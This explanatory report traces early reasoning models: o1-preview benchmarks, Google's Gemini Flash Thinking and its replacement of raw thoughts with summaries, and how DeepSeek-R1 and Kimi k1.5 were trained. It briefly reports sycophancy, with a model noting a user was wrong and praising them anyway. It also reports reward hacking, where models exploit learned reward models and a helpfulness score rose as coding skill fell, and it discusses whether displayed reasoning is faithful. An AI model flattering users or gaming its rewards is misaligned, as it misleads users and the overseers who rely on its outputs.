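o1-preview was not OpenAI's best model at mathematics, even among those it had released. The makers' own figures make this plain (the MATH column includes scores on the 500-problem selection):

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5% | 91.6% |
| o1-mini | 70.0% | 90.0% |
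| o1 (unreleased until December) | 74.4% | 94.8% |

On AIME, the two rivals led o1-preview by 5 and 8 points, or about one question on a fifteen-question exam. They trailed o1-mini by at least 17 points. A later comparison put o1-mini lower, at 63.6%, still well ahead of both. If Moonshot took o1-mini's best score to be the published 70.0%, then k0-math scored about 58%, which would make it the first to pass o1-preview on this exam. But nobody outside Moonshot had confirmed that figure, and k0-math specialized in mathematics.

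The MATH scores are close together near the top of the scale, and they depend on how a company runs the test. A reader on the forum LessWrong noticed that DeepSeek's chart listed GPT-4o at 76.6% on MATH, while OpenAI's o1 post listed it at 60.3%. The higher figure also came from OpenAI, in its original announcement of GPT-4o. Since OpenAI's own scores for the same model differed by 16 points, a 6-point lead between two companies' models is weak evidence on its own that one is better.

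Outside tests in the first weeks were too informal to settle the matter. The LessWrong thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024) includes a report from someone who spent a day with DeepSeek's model and found it "exactly on the same level" as o1-preview at high-school competition mathematics. The tester concluded that DeepSeek had not simply trained for the benchmarks, at least in mathematics. They also gave the model a short story they regularly used to test models, and it understood the story noticeably worse than even the original GPT-4, then more than a year and a half old. These are one person's trials, without published questions or scores, but like DeepSeek's own results, they show a model much better at mathematics than at other things.

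DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models both scored below o1-preview on GPQA, a science test. There are no scores to compare for general knowledge, because DeepSeek's six tests and Alibaba's four covered only mathematics, programming, science and logic.

QwQ also proved weaker at programming than its launch suggested. A competitor later tested it on LiveCodeBench problems from December 2024 to February 2025, which were too new to have been in its training data. QwQ solved 40.6% of them, compared with 53.1% for o1-mini and 67.2% for o1.

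The DeepSeek and Alibaba models had strengths more like those of the smaller o1-mini than those of o1-preview. They had reached o1-preview's level in the subject where answers are easiest to check automatically, but the evidence does not support a broader claim.

### What the makers disclosed, and where the method came from

Neither company explained how it had trained its model. Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* (2024) noted that DeepSeek released its preview without a model card (a standard summary of a model's design and testing) or a detailed account of its training. DeepSeek promised to release open models "soon", and it released the full DeepSeek-R1 with a technical report in January 2025.

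Alibaba published QwQ's parameters but no research paper, according to ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024). The parameters let anyone run the model and see its size, but they don't show which problems it was trained on, what was rewarded, or how much computing power the training took. The launch post credits the result to "deep exploration and countless trials", which is too vague to help an engineer. Alibaba was more open about QwQ-32B, the successor it released in March 2025. *Compact Reasoning* describes two stages of reinforcement learning for that model, the first rewarding correct responses and the second readability. Alibaba may have trained the earlier model similarly, but the later account doesn't establish that.

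The public demonstration is the best supported of the four channels. DeepSeek compared its model with o1-preview by name and presented it with the same kind of chart, and Willison thought QwQ was "clearly inspired" by o1. It is less clear whether either company started because of o1. Reports of a secret OpenAI reasoning project called Q* had circulated since late 2023, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that papers on this kind of training had been appearing for about a year. Ten weeks is also a short time to build such a model from nothing. DeepSeek, which already had GRPO, may well have been working on one before September and used o1's results to decide how much more to invest.

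The evidence that rival labs learned from o1's outputs is weaker. Another commenter argued that catching up is always easier once someone has shown that an idea works and given hints about it, such as OpenAI's sample traces. The commenter also saw similar verbal tics in DeepSeek's reasoning. QwQ had them too, writing "Wait, but maybe I miscounted" in Willison's strawberry test. DeepSeek and Alibaba could have taught their models this habit with examples modelled on o1's. But reinforcement learning could also have produced it without copying, because a model that checks its work gets more answers right.

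The Chinese words in the reasoning are similarly ambiguous. One user found them in 10–20% of the English chains of thought from DeepSeek's model, usually as direct translations of the expected English words. Others had seen o1-preview mix in words from several languages. Training that rewards the final answer doesn't penalize mixing languages, so all three models could have started doing it separately. This doesn't rule out training on o1's answers, and neither launch announcement settles the question.

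The clearest evidence that these projects drew on published research comes from the smaller ones. Marco-o1 used tree search and Skywork released process reward models, and both techniques were prominent in the literature before o1. For the two stronger models, a link to published research is only plausible. DeepSeek had published its own algorithm, but it did not say in November whether the preview used it.

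Strong base models probably helped as well. Alibaba built QwQ on its Qwen2.5 family. DeepSeek's preview scored 21% on AIME even with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning, more than twice GPT-4o's 9.3%. But that score comes from the finished model, so it doesn't show how much was due to the base model rather than the reasoning training.

After the November releases, the LessWrong commenter asked why Google and Anthropic had released nothing comparable if published papers, rumours and a capable base model were enough for DeepSeek. The commenter doubted that DeepSeek had more computing power or better researchers than both, and suggested that the two companies might still be working through safety concerns, or that Anthropic might already have such a model and be using it privately to train the Claude models it sold. Google released its own reasoning model on 19 December, less than a month after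 QwQ, so the simplest explanation in its case is that the model wasn't ready yet.

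## How did Google answer, and why did it show the model's reasoning?

Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024, 14 weeks after o1-preview. It was free and, unlike o1, displayed its full chain of thought. Google improved the model in January 2025 and released the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Over the same months, it stopped showing the raw reasoning, first in the developer API and then everywhere else.

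### The two versions of Flash Thinking

Google built the model on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it had released eight days earlier. Flash is the fast, inexpensive line of Gemini models. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called 2.0 Flash a "workhorse model with low latency" (Hassabis, 2024). A fast, cheap model suits reasoning because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the user gets an answer.

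The December version was experimental and had tight limits. According to Google's developer page, it accepted up to 32,000 tokens of input, produced up to 8,000 tokens of output, and could not search the web or run code. The mathematics trace that OpenAI had published with o1 is more than twice as long as that output limit. If the limit covered the model's thoughts as well as its answer, Google's model had far less room for reasoning. Google's staff promoted it with worked examples, including demonstrations in physics and probability and a puzzle that combined pictures and text (9to5Google, 2024).

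On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, Google replaced this version with a better one. It accepted 1 million tokens, enough for a large codebase or a stack of research papers, and it could run code. According to 9to5Google (2025), it could also produce longer outputs, and its answers contradicted its reasoning less often. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares its scores with those of its rivals. MMMU is a test with questions that involve images.

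| Test | Gemini, "earlier version" | Gemini, 21 January | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.5% | 73.3% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.6% | 74.2% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMMU | 70.7% | 75.4% | 78.2% | not given |

The article attributes the scores in the first column to the December model, but they may belong to ordinary 2.0 Flash, which did not reason at length. If so, the table shows how much the reasoning training added, not how much Google improved the model in a month.

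By these figures, the January model was almost level with o1 in mathematics and about three points behind it on the other two tests. Epoch AI found a larger gap in mathematics, listing 58% for the January model, 73% for o1 and 53% for R1. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the January model scored 134, R1 139 and o1 141. The January model still ranked fourth of the 89 models that Epoch tracked at the time.

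The million-token input was also less of an advantage than it sounds. On Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models handle long texts, Epoch lists 53% for Google's model and 83% for o1, which accepted only 128,000 tokens. Users liked the model more than these results suggest. The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* reported that it took first place in Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, though their votes measure which answer they prefer, not whether it is correct.

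Developers could experiment with both versions for free while Google tested them. OpenRouter (2024), a marketplace for language models, listed the December version at $0 per million tokens. That price doesn't show what the model cost to run.

### What Google already had

Jack Rae, the technical lead for Google's work on thinking, gave the fullest account of how the project began in a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Scaling "Thinking"*. Rae said that Google had been using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers for at least a year, and had already shipped Gemini models trained this way. Getting a model to think at length before answering was new. Google assembled groups to work on that in "September, October time". Within about a month the groups had results they considered breakthroughs, and Google shipped a model in December.

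That was just after OpenAI announced o1-preview, so the timing fits a direct response, though Rae did not say it was one. When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked why so many laboratories had built similar models at once, Rae said that even very small bits of information about where a model is improving now draw researchers in fast, as with test-time compute. He came close to acknowledging that o1's public demonstration mattered. Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model*, went further and wrote that Flash Thinking used techniques pioneered by o1. This is fair for the long chain of thought, but by Rae's account the reinforcement learning predated o1's release.

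Google had plenty of relevant research. Snell and colleagues had run their test-time compute experiments on Google's PaLM 2, and DeepMind had trained AlphaProof on proofs that a program could check. In an X post quoted by VentureBeat, Hassabis said Google had been "pioneering these types of planning systems for over a decade", starting with AlphaGo. The link to AlphaGo is looser than he made it sound, because AlphaGo searched through possible moves and Google has not described any such search in Flash Thinking. Instead, Google probably carried over its experience with reinforcement learning, which Rae said gave it a low barrier to entry. He said the model had started to correct itself and explore different ideas "just with reinforcement learning", and that the team had not known this was possible until they saw it.

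Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and trains and runs Gemini on them, so it depended less than most rivals on scarce Nvidia processors. Google has not disclosed how much computing power Flash Thinking took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chips affected the model's release date.

The work was still difficult, even with these advantages. Rae explained that a reinforcement learning setup can have five faults at once, so fixing one changes nothing and people give up on an idea that would have worked. He also found that asking people to write down their reasoning produced data of little use. He thought ordinary text was more promising, because essays and online discussions already contained many examples of people explaining how they would solve a problem. He believed this was partly why models learned to reason so easily.

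He would not say exactly how the model was trained. The team tried human-written data, synthetic data distilled from models, and end-to-end reinforcement learning, then kept whatever worked best, with some preference for simplicity. He did not say which models had produced the synthetic data. Google has also not disclosed how it rewarded Flash Thinking or how many problems it trained on, so its account is about as incomplete as OpenAI's.

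### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, some weeks before it published the safety documents. In *Gemini 2.5*, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, credited the model's improvement to "a significantly enhanced base model" and better post-training. He also announced that Google would build thinking into all its future models instead of selling it as a separate line. Google later scheduled the Flash Thinking models for shutdown on 2 December 2025.

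According to ETCentric's *Google Debuts Next-Gen Reasoning Models with Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google said that 2.5 Pro outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from hundreds of specialists. Kavukcuoglu described this as the best result for a model without tools. He also claimed the lead on GPQA and the 2025 AIME without majority voting, so Google was not comparing its own consensus scores with other companies' single attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, 2.5 Pro scored 63.8% with an agent setup that Google had customised. That score is harder to compare with other companies' results because such a setup can raise it.

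By early summer OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind then published a comparison with a later version of 2.5 Pro. All the scores here are for single attempts:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 | OpenAI o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 21.6% | 20.3% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
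| AIME 2025 | 88.0% | 88.9% | 92.7% | 75.5% |
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $40 | $4.40 | $75 |

Google's price rose to $15 for inputs of more than 200,000 tokens. Its model narrowly beat o3 on two tests at a quarter of the price, but OpenAI's cheaper o4-mini beat both models in mathematics. Google chose the tests and compiled the table. Even so, Google had trailed o1 on all three of its headline tests in January, and it now led OpenAI's best models on some tests and trailed them on others.

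Labenz had a similar impression before Google contacted him about the interview. He gave 2.5 Pro about 400,000 tokens of a research team's code and asked it to add an extension while disturbing the existing work as little as possible. He was struck by its command of the code, and called it the first Google model he would rank first in many important respects. This was one person's trial, but it tested the use of a very long input, where Epoch's results for Flash Thinking had been poor.

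### From raw thoughts to summaries

When Google launched Flash Thinking, anyone could read its reasoning in AI Studio, the company's website for trying out models. Developers could also get the reasoning through the Gemini API, which lets their own programs call the model. Each reply had two parts, with a label marking the thought. In early February Google added the model to the Gemini app for consumers, as 9to5Google's *Gemini app adding 2.0 Pro and 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental* reported. Rae confirmed in the spring that the app and AI Studio both still showed the raw reasoning.

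Google never published a full explanation of why it chose to show the model's reasoning. Rae said that the safety team, researchers and leadership all contributed to such decisions, that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wanted to understand the pros and cons, and that he did not weigh in himself. He said the purpose was to learn from how people used an experimental model. Visible reasoning also had an obvious commercial attraction, since o1's users could not get it, and Google made it the centre of the launch.

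Rae described the first version's thoughts as "quite templated", with the model breaking down each problem in much the same way. The thoughts were usually in English, even when the question was not, and the team debated whether that made for a bad product. Some people feared that showing the thoughts would create pressure to train them to look nice, which OpenAI had warned against. When Labenz asked whether Google treated such training as taboo, Rae said that the thoughts should be faithful to what the model was computing, and that Google would probably not want to add objectives that encouraged deceit. That answer leaves open whether Google trained the thoughts for style.

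Google removed the thoughts from the API first. By late January, Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* told developers that they would now receive thoughts only if they requested them. Within days, requesting them stopped working too. Siddharth_Deshpande (2025), in *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, posted on 31 January that 100 queries had returned no thoughts. A Google employee later replied there that the team had decided to show thoughts only in AI Studio, but gave no reason. Developers' programs had been able to collect Gemini's raw reasoning for about six weeks.

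At its I/O conference in May 2025, Google replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio with summaries and added the same summaries to the API. In its *Gemini 2.5* announcement that month, Google said the summaries sorted the reasoning under headers with key details, and presented this "more structured, streamlined format" as a benefit to developers and users.

Many developers disagreed. The opening post of *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, called the change "a fundamental downgrade" and drew 107 likes. Developers had used the raw text to find where the model had misread an instruction and correct the prompt. One pointed out that users could no longer check the number of thinking tokens they were billed for. Another had cancelled a subscription, and a third said DeepSeek-R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini.

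Some users had also found the reasoning more honest than the answers. One gave the example of the model noting that the user was clearly wrong, then deciding to stay positive and praise them anyway. Users need to know when the model thinks they are wrong, and a summary could leave that out.

Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the main reply, which VentureBeat also reported. Some users believed that replacing the raw thoughts with summaries had made the answers worse. Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic" because the model still reasoned in full before the summary was made. He argued that very few people read the thoughts in the consumer app, and that summaries were a step forward for the API, which had shown nothing for months. They were a step forward there only because Google had switched the thoughts off in January. He accepted that developers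 had good uses for the raw text and said restoring it in AI Studio was "something we can explore". Another product manager promised earlier notice of changes and said the team had weighed many pros and cons, but didn't list them.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that the developers might be losing less than they thought. Experiments had shown that models trained on false reasoning with correct answers can learn to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning, so the reasoning a model displays may be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Even so, a developer who sees the model misstate the question can fix the prompt.

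Kambhampati also pointed out that raw reasoning is valuable for distillation, and a user in the forum thread suspected that this was Google's real motive. Researchers did train an open model, s1, on Gemini's visible reasoning. Neither Kilpatrick nor the other product manager mentioned distillation in their replies, but the order of events fits a concern about copying better than one about readability. If long, messy thoughts had been the main problem, Google would have started with the consumer app. Instead, it started with the API, where a program can collect thousands of traces overnight, and left the text on websites where people mostly read it one answer at a time. In May it also gave developers "thought signatures", encrypted versions of the reasoning that their programs could pass back to the model in a later turn but could not read.

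## How were DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 trained?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, each with a technical report explaining how the model was trained. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had not published such explanations for their reasoning models. Both methods were simpler than many outsiders had expected. The two companies had their models attempt a large number of problems, checked the final answers and reinforced the attempts that had succeeded. Neither relied on step-by-step scoring or tree search.

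DeepSeek has published its account of R1's training three times. It released the first version, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with the model. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement on the training questions, the cost and the model's safety. DeepSeek then added most of the new material to the original report in January 2026. Moonshot's account of its model's training is *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025).

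### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, to see how much reinforcement learning alone could improve reasoning. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual step of fine-tuning on worked solutions. Solutions written by people often leave out the checking and rethinking behind them, so DeepSeek suspected that a model trained to imitate them would be slower to find good ways of reasoning.

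Each training step had four parts:

1. Put 32 questions into a short template. It tells the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but doesn't tell it to check its work or try several approaches.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to each question.
3. Have a program reward each answer for being correct and for keeping the reasoning between the markers. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the code on test cases.
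4. Use GRPO to compare each answer with the other 15 to the same question, and adjust the model's parameters.

DeepSeek repeated this about 10,400 times, so the model wrote some 5.3 million answers.

R1-Zero was trained with the same algorithm that had gained DeepSeek only five points on MATH a year earlier, but the base model was far stronger and the settings were much looser. DeepSeekMath had capped answers at 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero could write 32,768, and 65,536 towards the end of training. DeepSeek cut the weight of the penalty for drifting from a reference model from 0.04 to 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from where it began. DeepSeek also dropped the learned reward model, because it had found that a model can learn to exploit one during a long training run.

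R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the first version of the report, or to 77.9%, according to the later version. R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are the same in both versions, so DeepSeek may have retested the same model on AIME instead of training it further. On MATH problems, most of the improvement came from the hardest of the five difficulty levels, where accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% on the easier levels.

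Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the token limit around step 8,200. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the model's reasoning and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The researchers called one passage, in which the model stopped to reconsider an equation, an "aha moment".

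Readers had suspected that the verbal tics in DeepSeek's November preview came from o1. By these counts, R1-Zero wrote "wait" more often as training went on, even though it had not been fine-tuned on example traces. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out the habit without o1's traces at that stage, although the base model could have picked up similar text during pretraining.

GRPO was probably not essential. When DeepSeek compared it with the older PPO on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO after researchers adjusted that setting. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it needed less tuning and memory, but a rival with plenty of chips could probably have used either.

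R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chatbot built on the same base, scored 86.1%. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and V3 scored 49.6%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to keep the reasoning and fix these problems. It published scores after each one:

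| Test | R1-Zero | After written examples | After reasoning training | After second fine-tuning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IFEval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
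| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, to make the reasoning readable and avoid the unstable early phase of training a raw base model. Most of the examples began as R1-Zero's solutions to a varied set of problems. DeepSeek kept the correct, legible ones and had people rewrite some in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more, using those as a guide, and people checked the results.

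DeepSeek chose to have R1 write its reasoning in the first person because users found that more engaging. The supplement to the Nature paper acknowledges that this may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the vivid style mainly to DeepSeek's engineering. R1-Zero's plainer traces are therefore stronger evidence of what reinforcement learning produces than phrases like "Hmm, let me think" in R1's.

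The examples helped R1 follow instructions but cost it 19 points on AIME. DeepSeek blamed the small size of the set.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic then recovered most of the loss. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language, to keep the model from mixing languages again. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek also set ε, the clip in the GRPO formula, to 10 (it was 0.2 in the earlier example), so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before the clip took effect.

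By now the model could reason legibly, but its training had covered little besides problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek used the model to write several answers to each of many reasoning questions, and kept about 600,000 correct ones. When a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, many from V3's training set. Nearly half of the combined set was mathematics and about a quarter was programming.

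DeepSeek then returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set. This is close to what Zelikman and colleagues had done in STaR. The largest gain in the table at this stage was in code editing, from 25.6% to 44.8%.

The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, for general use. DeepSeek still used rules to reward answers to reasoning problems. For everything else, it used one learned model to score helpfulness, with 66,000 questions, and another to score harmlessness, with 12,000. These learned scorers were easier to exploit than the rules. In one test, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces problems, so DeepSeek used the learned rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that this order was necessary because learned rewards become workable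 only once the model's reasoning is firmly established.

The final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended questions, from 62.1% to 87.6%. A version of GPT-4 judges the answers, so the score measures another model's preferences. DeepSeek called the gains in mathematics and programming marginal. That is fair for the AIME mathematics test but not for Codeforces programming contests, where R1's rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage.

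DeepSeek scored only R1's answers for helpfulness, but it scored both the answers and the chain of thought for harmlessness. OpenAI had warned against training on the chain of thought in this way when it announced o1.

The four stages together added less than two points to R1-Zero's later AIME score. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on GPQA and on China's national high-school math olympiad, where it got 88.1% against R1's 78.8%. The simple loop could thus produce most of R1's mathematical ability, and the rest of the pipeline served mainly to make the model usable.

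### What did not work

DeepSeek also described its failures, which may have been as useful to other labs as its successful method. It had started with smaller base models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer.

It then gave three reasons why process reward models had worked poorly. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labeling is too slow to do in bulk. Finally, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, which would then need retraining. Process reward models did help pick the best of several finished answers, but not enough to justify the extra computing power in large-scale training.

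DeepSeek modelled its tree search on AlphaGo. It split answers into parts, and a second model, the value model, estimated which partial solutions were promising. DeepSeek then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process. A language model can continue a sentence in vastly more ways than the few hundred moves, at most, open to a Go player, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each partial solution. This sometimes left the model stuck on a mediocre one. The value model was also hard to train well, and the search depended on its estimates. Search with a ready-made value model could improve answers, but DeepSeek couldn't get the model to keep improving through its own searches.

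Qin, Wang, Zeng and their colleagues had centred their attempts to explain or rebuild o1 on these techniques. DeepSeek added that its failures don't prove the techniques useless. It gave no scores for either experiment, so outsiders can't tell how close they came to succeeding. Still, DeepSeek had far more computing power than the academic groups and had itself recommended both ideas a year earlier, so its decision to abandon them is some evidence against them.

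### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 could take images as well as text. Moonshot first fine-tuned it as an ordinary assistant, then on a small set of long solutions that showed planning, checking and backtracking, and then began reinforcement learning.

Moonshot left multiple-choice and true-or-false questions out of Kimi k1.5's training because a model can get them right by luck, and left out proofs because they are hard to check. It then asked a model to guess each remaining answer without any reasoning, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right. Training started with easier questions and later favoured those that the model often failed. Moonshot used test cases to check programs. In mathematics, the same answer can take many forms, so Moonshot trained a second model to compare each answer with the known solution. It used a version that reasoned before giving its verdict,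 which was right in 98.5% of spot checks, compared with 84.4% for a version that gave a score directly.

#### Long answers and partial rollouts

Moonshot considered two things key to its results: long context and a better way of updating the model. It raised the context limit during reinforcement learning to 128,000 tokens, and accuracy on hard problems kept rising as answers grew longer. Moonshot also explained why long context could replace tree search. A search program tries a step, evaluates it, and goes back if necessary. One long text can record all of these steps, including the failed branches. A model with a long enough context can therefore learn to search within its own chain of thought, without a separate program to manage the branches.

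Such long answers make training inefficient. If most answers in a batch take 5,000 tokens and one takes 100,000, most of the chips sit idle until the last one is finished. Moonshot's solution was the partial rollout, which limits how many tokens of each answer are generated per round. If an answer isn't finished, the system saves it and continues from the same point in the next round. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, for example, an answer of 25,000 would take three rounds. The system also stops an answer early when it begins to repeat itself.

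#### The policy update

In each round, Moonshot looked for a new model that would earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the current one. A number τ sets how heavily the change counts against the reward. The exact solution multiplies the current model's probability of each possible answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

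Suppose the model answers the potato sum correctly half the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and τ is 1. The probability of a correct answer is multiplied by about 2.72, and the probability of a wrong one stays the same. After both are rescaled to add up to 1, the model should be right 73% of the time. A second round would raise that to 88%.

Nobody can set the probabilities of whole answers directly, so Moonshot adjusted the parameters to bring the model closer to that solution. For each sampled answer, training reduces

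L = (r − r̄ − τ ln(π / π_old))²

where r̄ is the average reward of the answers sampled for that question, and π and π_old are the answer's probabilities under the new model and the current one. (The exact solution has a slightly different quantity in place of r̄, but Moonshot found that the average worked well.)

At the start of a round, π equals π_old, so the logarithm is zero and each answer's weight in the update depends only on r − r̄. If one of four answers is correct, it gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. GRPO would give them +1.73 and −0.58, which have the same three-to-one ratio. The two methods therefore initially update the model in the same direction for any single question. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes only how much that question counts compared with others.

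Moonshot, like DeepSeek, did without PPO's second network. A network that scores progress would penalize a mistake even if the model then corrected it and reached the right answer. Moonshot wanted the model to keep exploring and recovering from mistakes, so it rewarded the answer as a whole. DeepSeek instead argued that the result can't be reliably predicted from a half-finished chain of thought, since the model may later reverse what it has written.

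#### The length penalty

Kimi's answers grew much longer during reinforcement learning, which made training and use more expensive. Moonshot therefore compared the lengths of the answers to each question and gave each a score

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The shortest answer gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct answer receives λ as an extra reward, whether positive or negative. A wrong answer can only lose by it, so the model has nothing to gain from being wrong quickly. For four answers to the potato sum:

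| Answer | Length in tokens | λ | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 | 200 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 46 | 100 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 322 | 400 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 312 | 500 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Moonshot weighted the extra reward before adding it to the main reward. Applying the penalty from the start slowed learning, so Moonshot first trained without it.

#### From long reasoning to short

Moonshot also tried four ways of using its long-reasoning model to improve a version that answered more briefly. It averaged the two models' parameters, fine-tuned on the shortest correct answer out of eight sampled for each question, and trained the model to prefer short correct answers to longer ones. The fourth method, further reinforcement learning with the length penalty and a much lower token limit, gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used.

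The resulting short model solved 60.8% of AIME problems with an average of 3,272 tokens. Moonshot advertised an advantage of up to 550% over GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matches the gap between this score and GPT-4o's 9.3% on the same exam. Kimi's short model probably still used several times as many tokens as GPT-4o, whose answers averaged 711 tokens when DeepSeek tested it on a different set of competition problems.

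### The recipes side by side

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand rewritten solutions | Ordinary assistant fine-tuned on a small set of long solutions |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Check in mathematics | Rule-based comparison with the known answer | Learned model that reasons, then compares |
| Multiple-choice questions | 22,000 in science | Left out |
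| What an answer is compared with | Average of its group, divided by the spread | Average of its group |
| Limit on change | Clip and a small drift penalty | Squared drift penalty |
| Longest answers in training | 32,768 tokens (65,536 for R1-Zero) | 128,000 tokens |
| Penalty for length | None | After an initial phase |
| Step scoring or tree search | Tried and dropped | Not used |
| Parameters | Published | Not published |

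DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods differ in many details but agree on the main points. Both have the model write long answers, reward the result, compare answers within a group, and do without a second network to estimate progress. The companies published within days of each other, so neither could have taken its recipe from the other's report. This suggests that the details mattered less than the basic loop. For example, Moonshot excluded multiple-choice questions, while DeepSeek used 22,000 of them, with four to eight options each, and still got good results.

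Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek wrote that no published approach had matched o1's general reasoning, and Moonshot's Kimi Team wrote that earlier work had "not produced competitive results". Both still built on earlier research. DeepSeek used its own GRPO algorithm, and Moonshot used known mathematics for updating a model in small steps. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the two models, credits o1 with pioneering the approach. Both companies' reports use o1 as the standard to match, which fits that view, but neither gives a start date for the work.

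### The cost of R1

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in the Nature supplement, eight months after the model's release. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each of its Nvidia H800 chips:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours on 512 chips, so the two main runs took less than two weeks in total. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers cost about four cents each.

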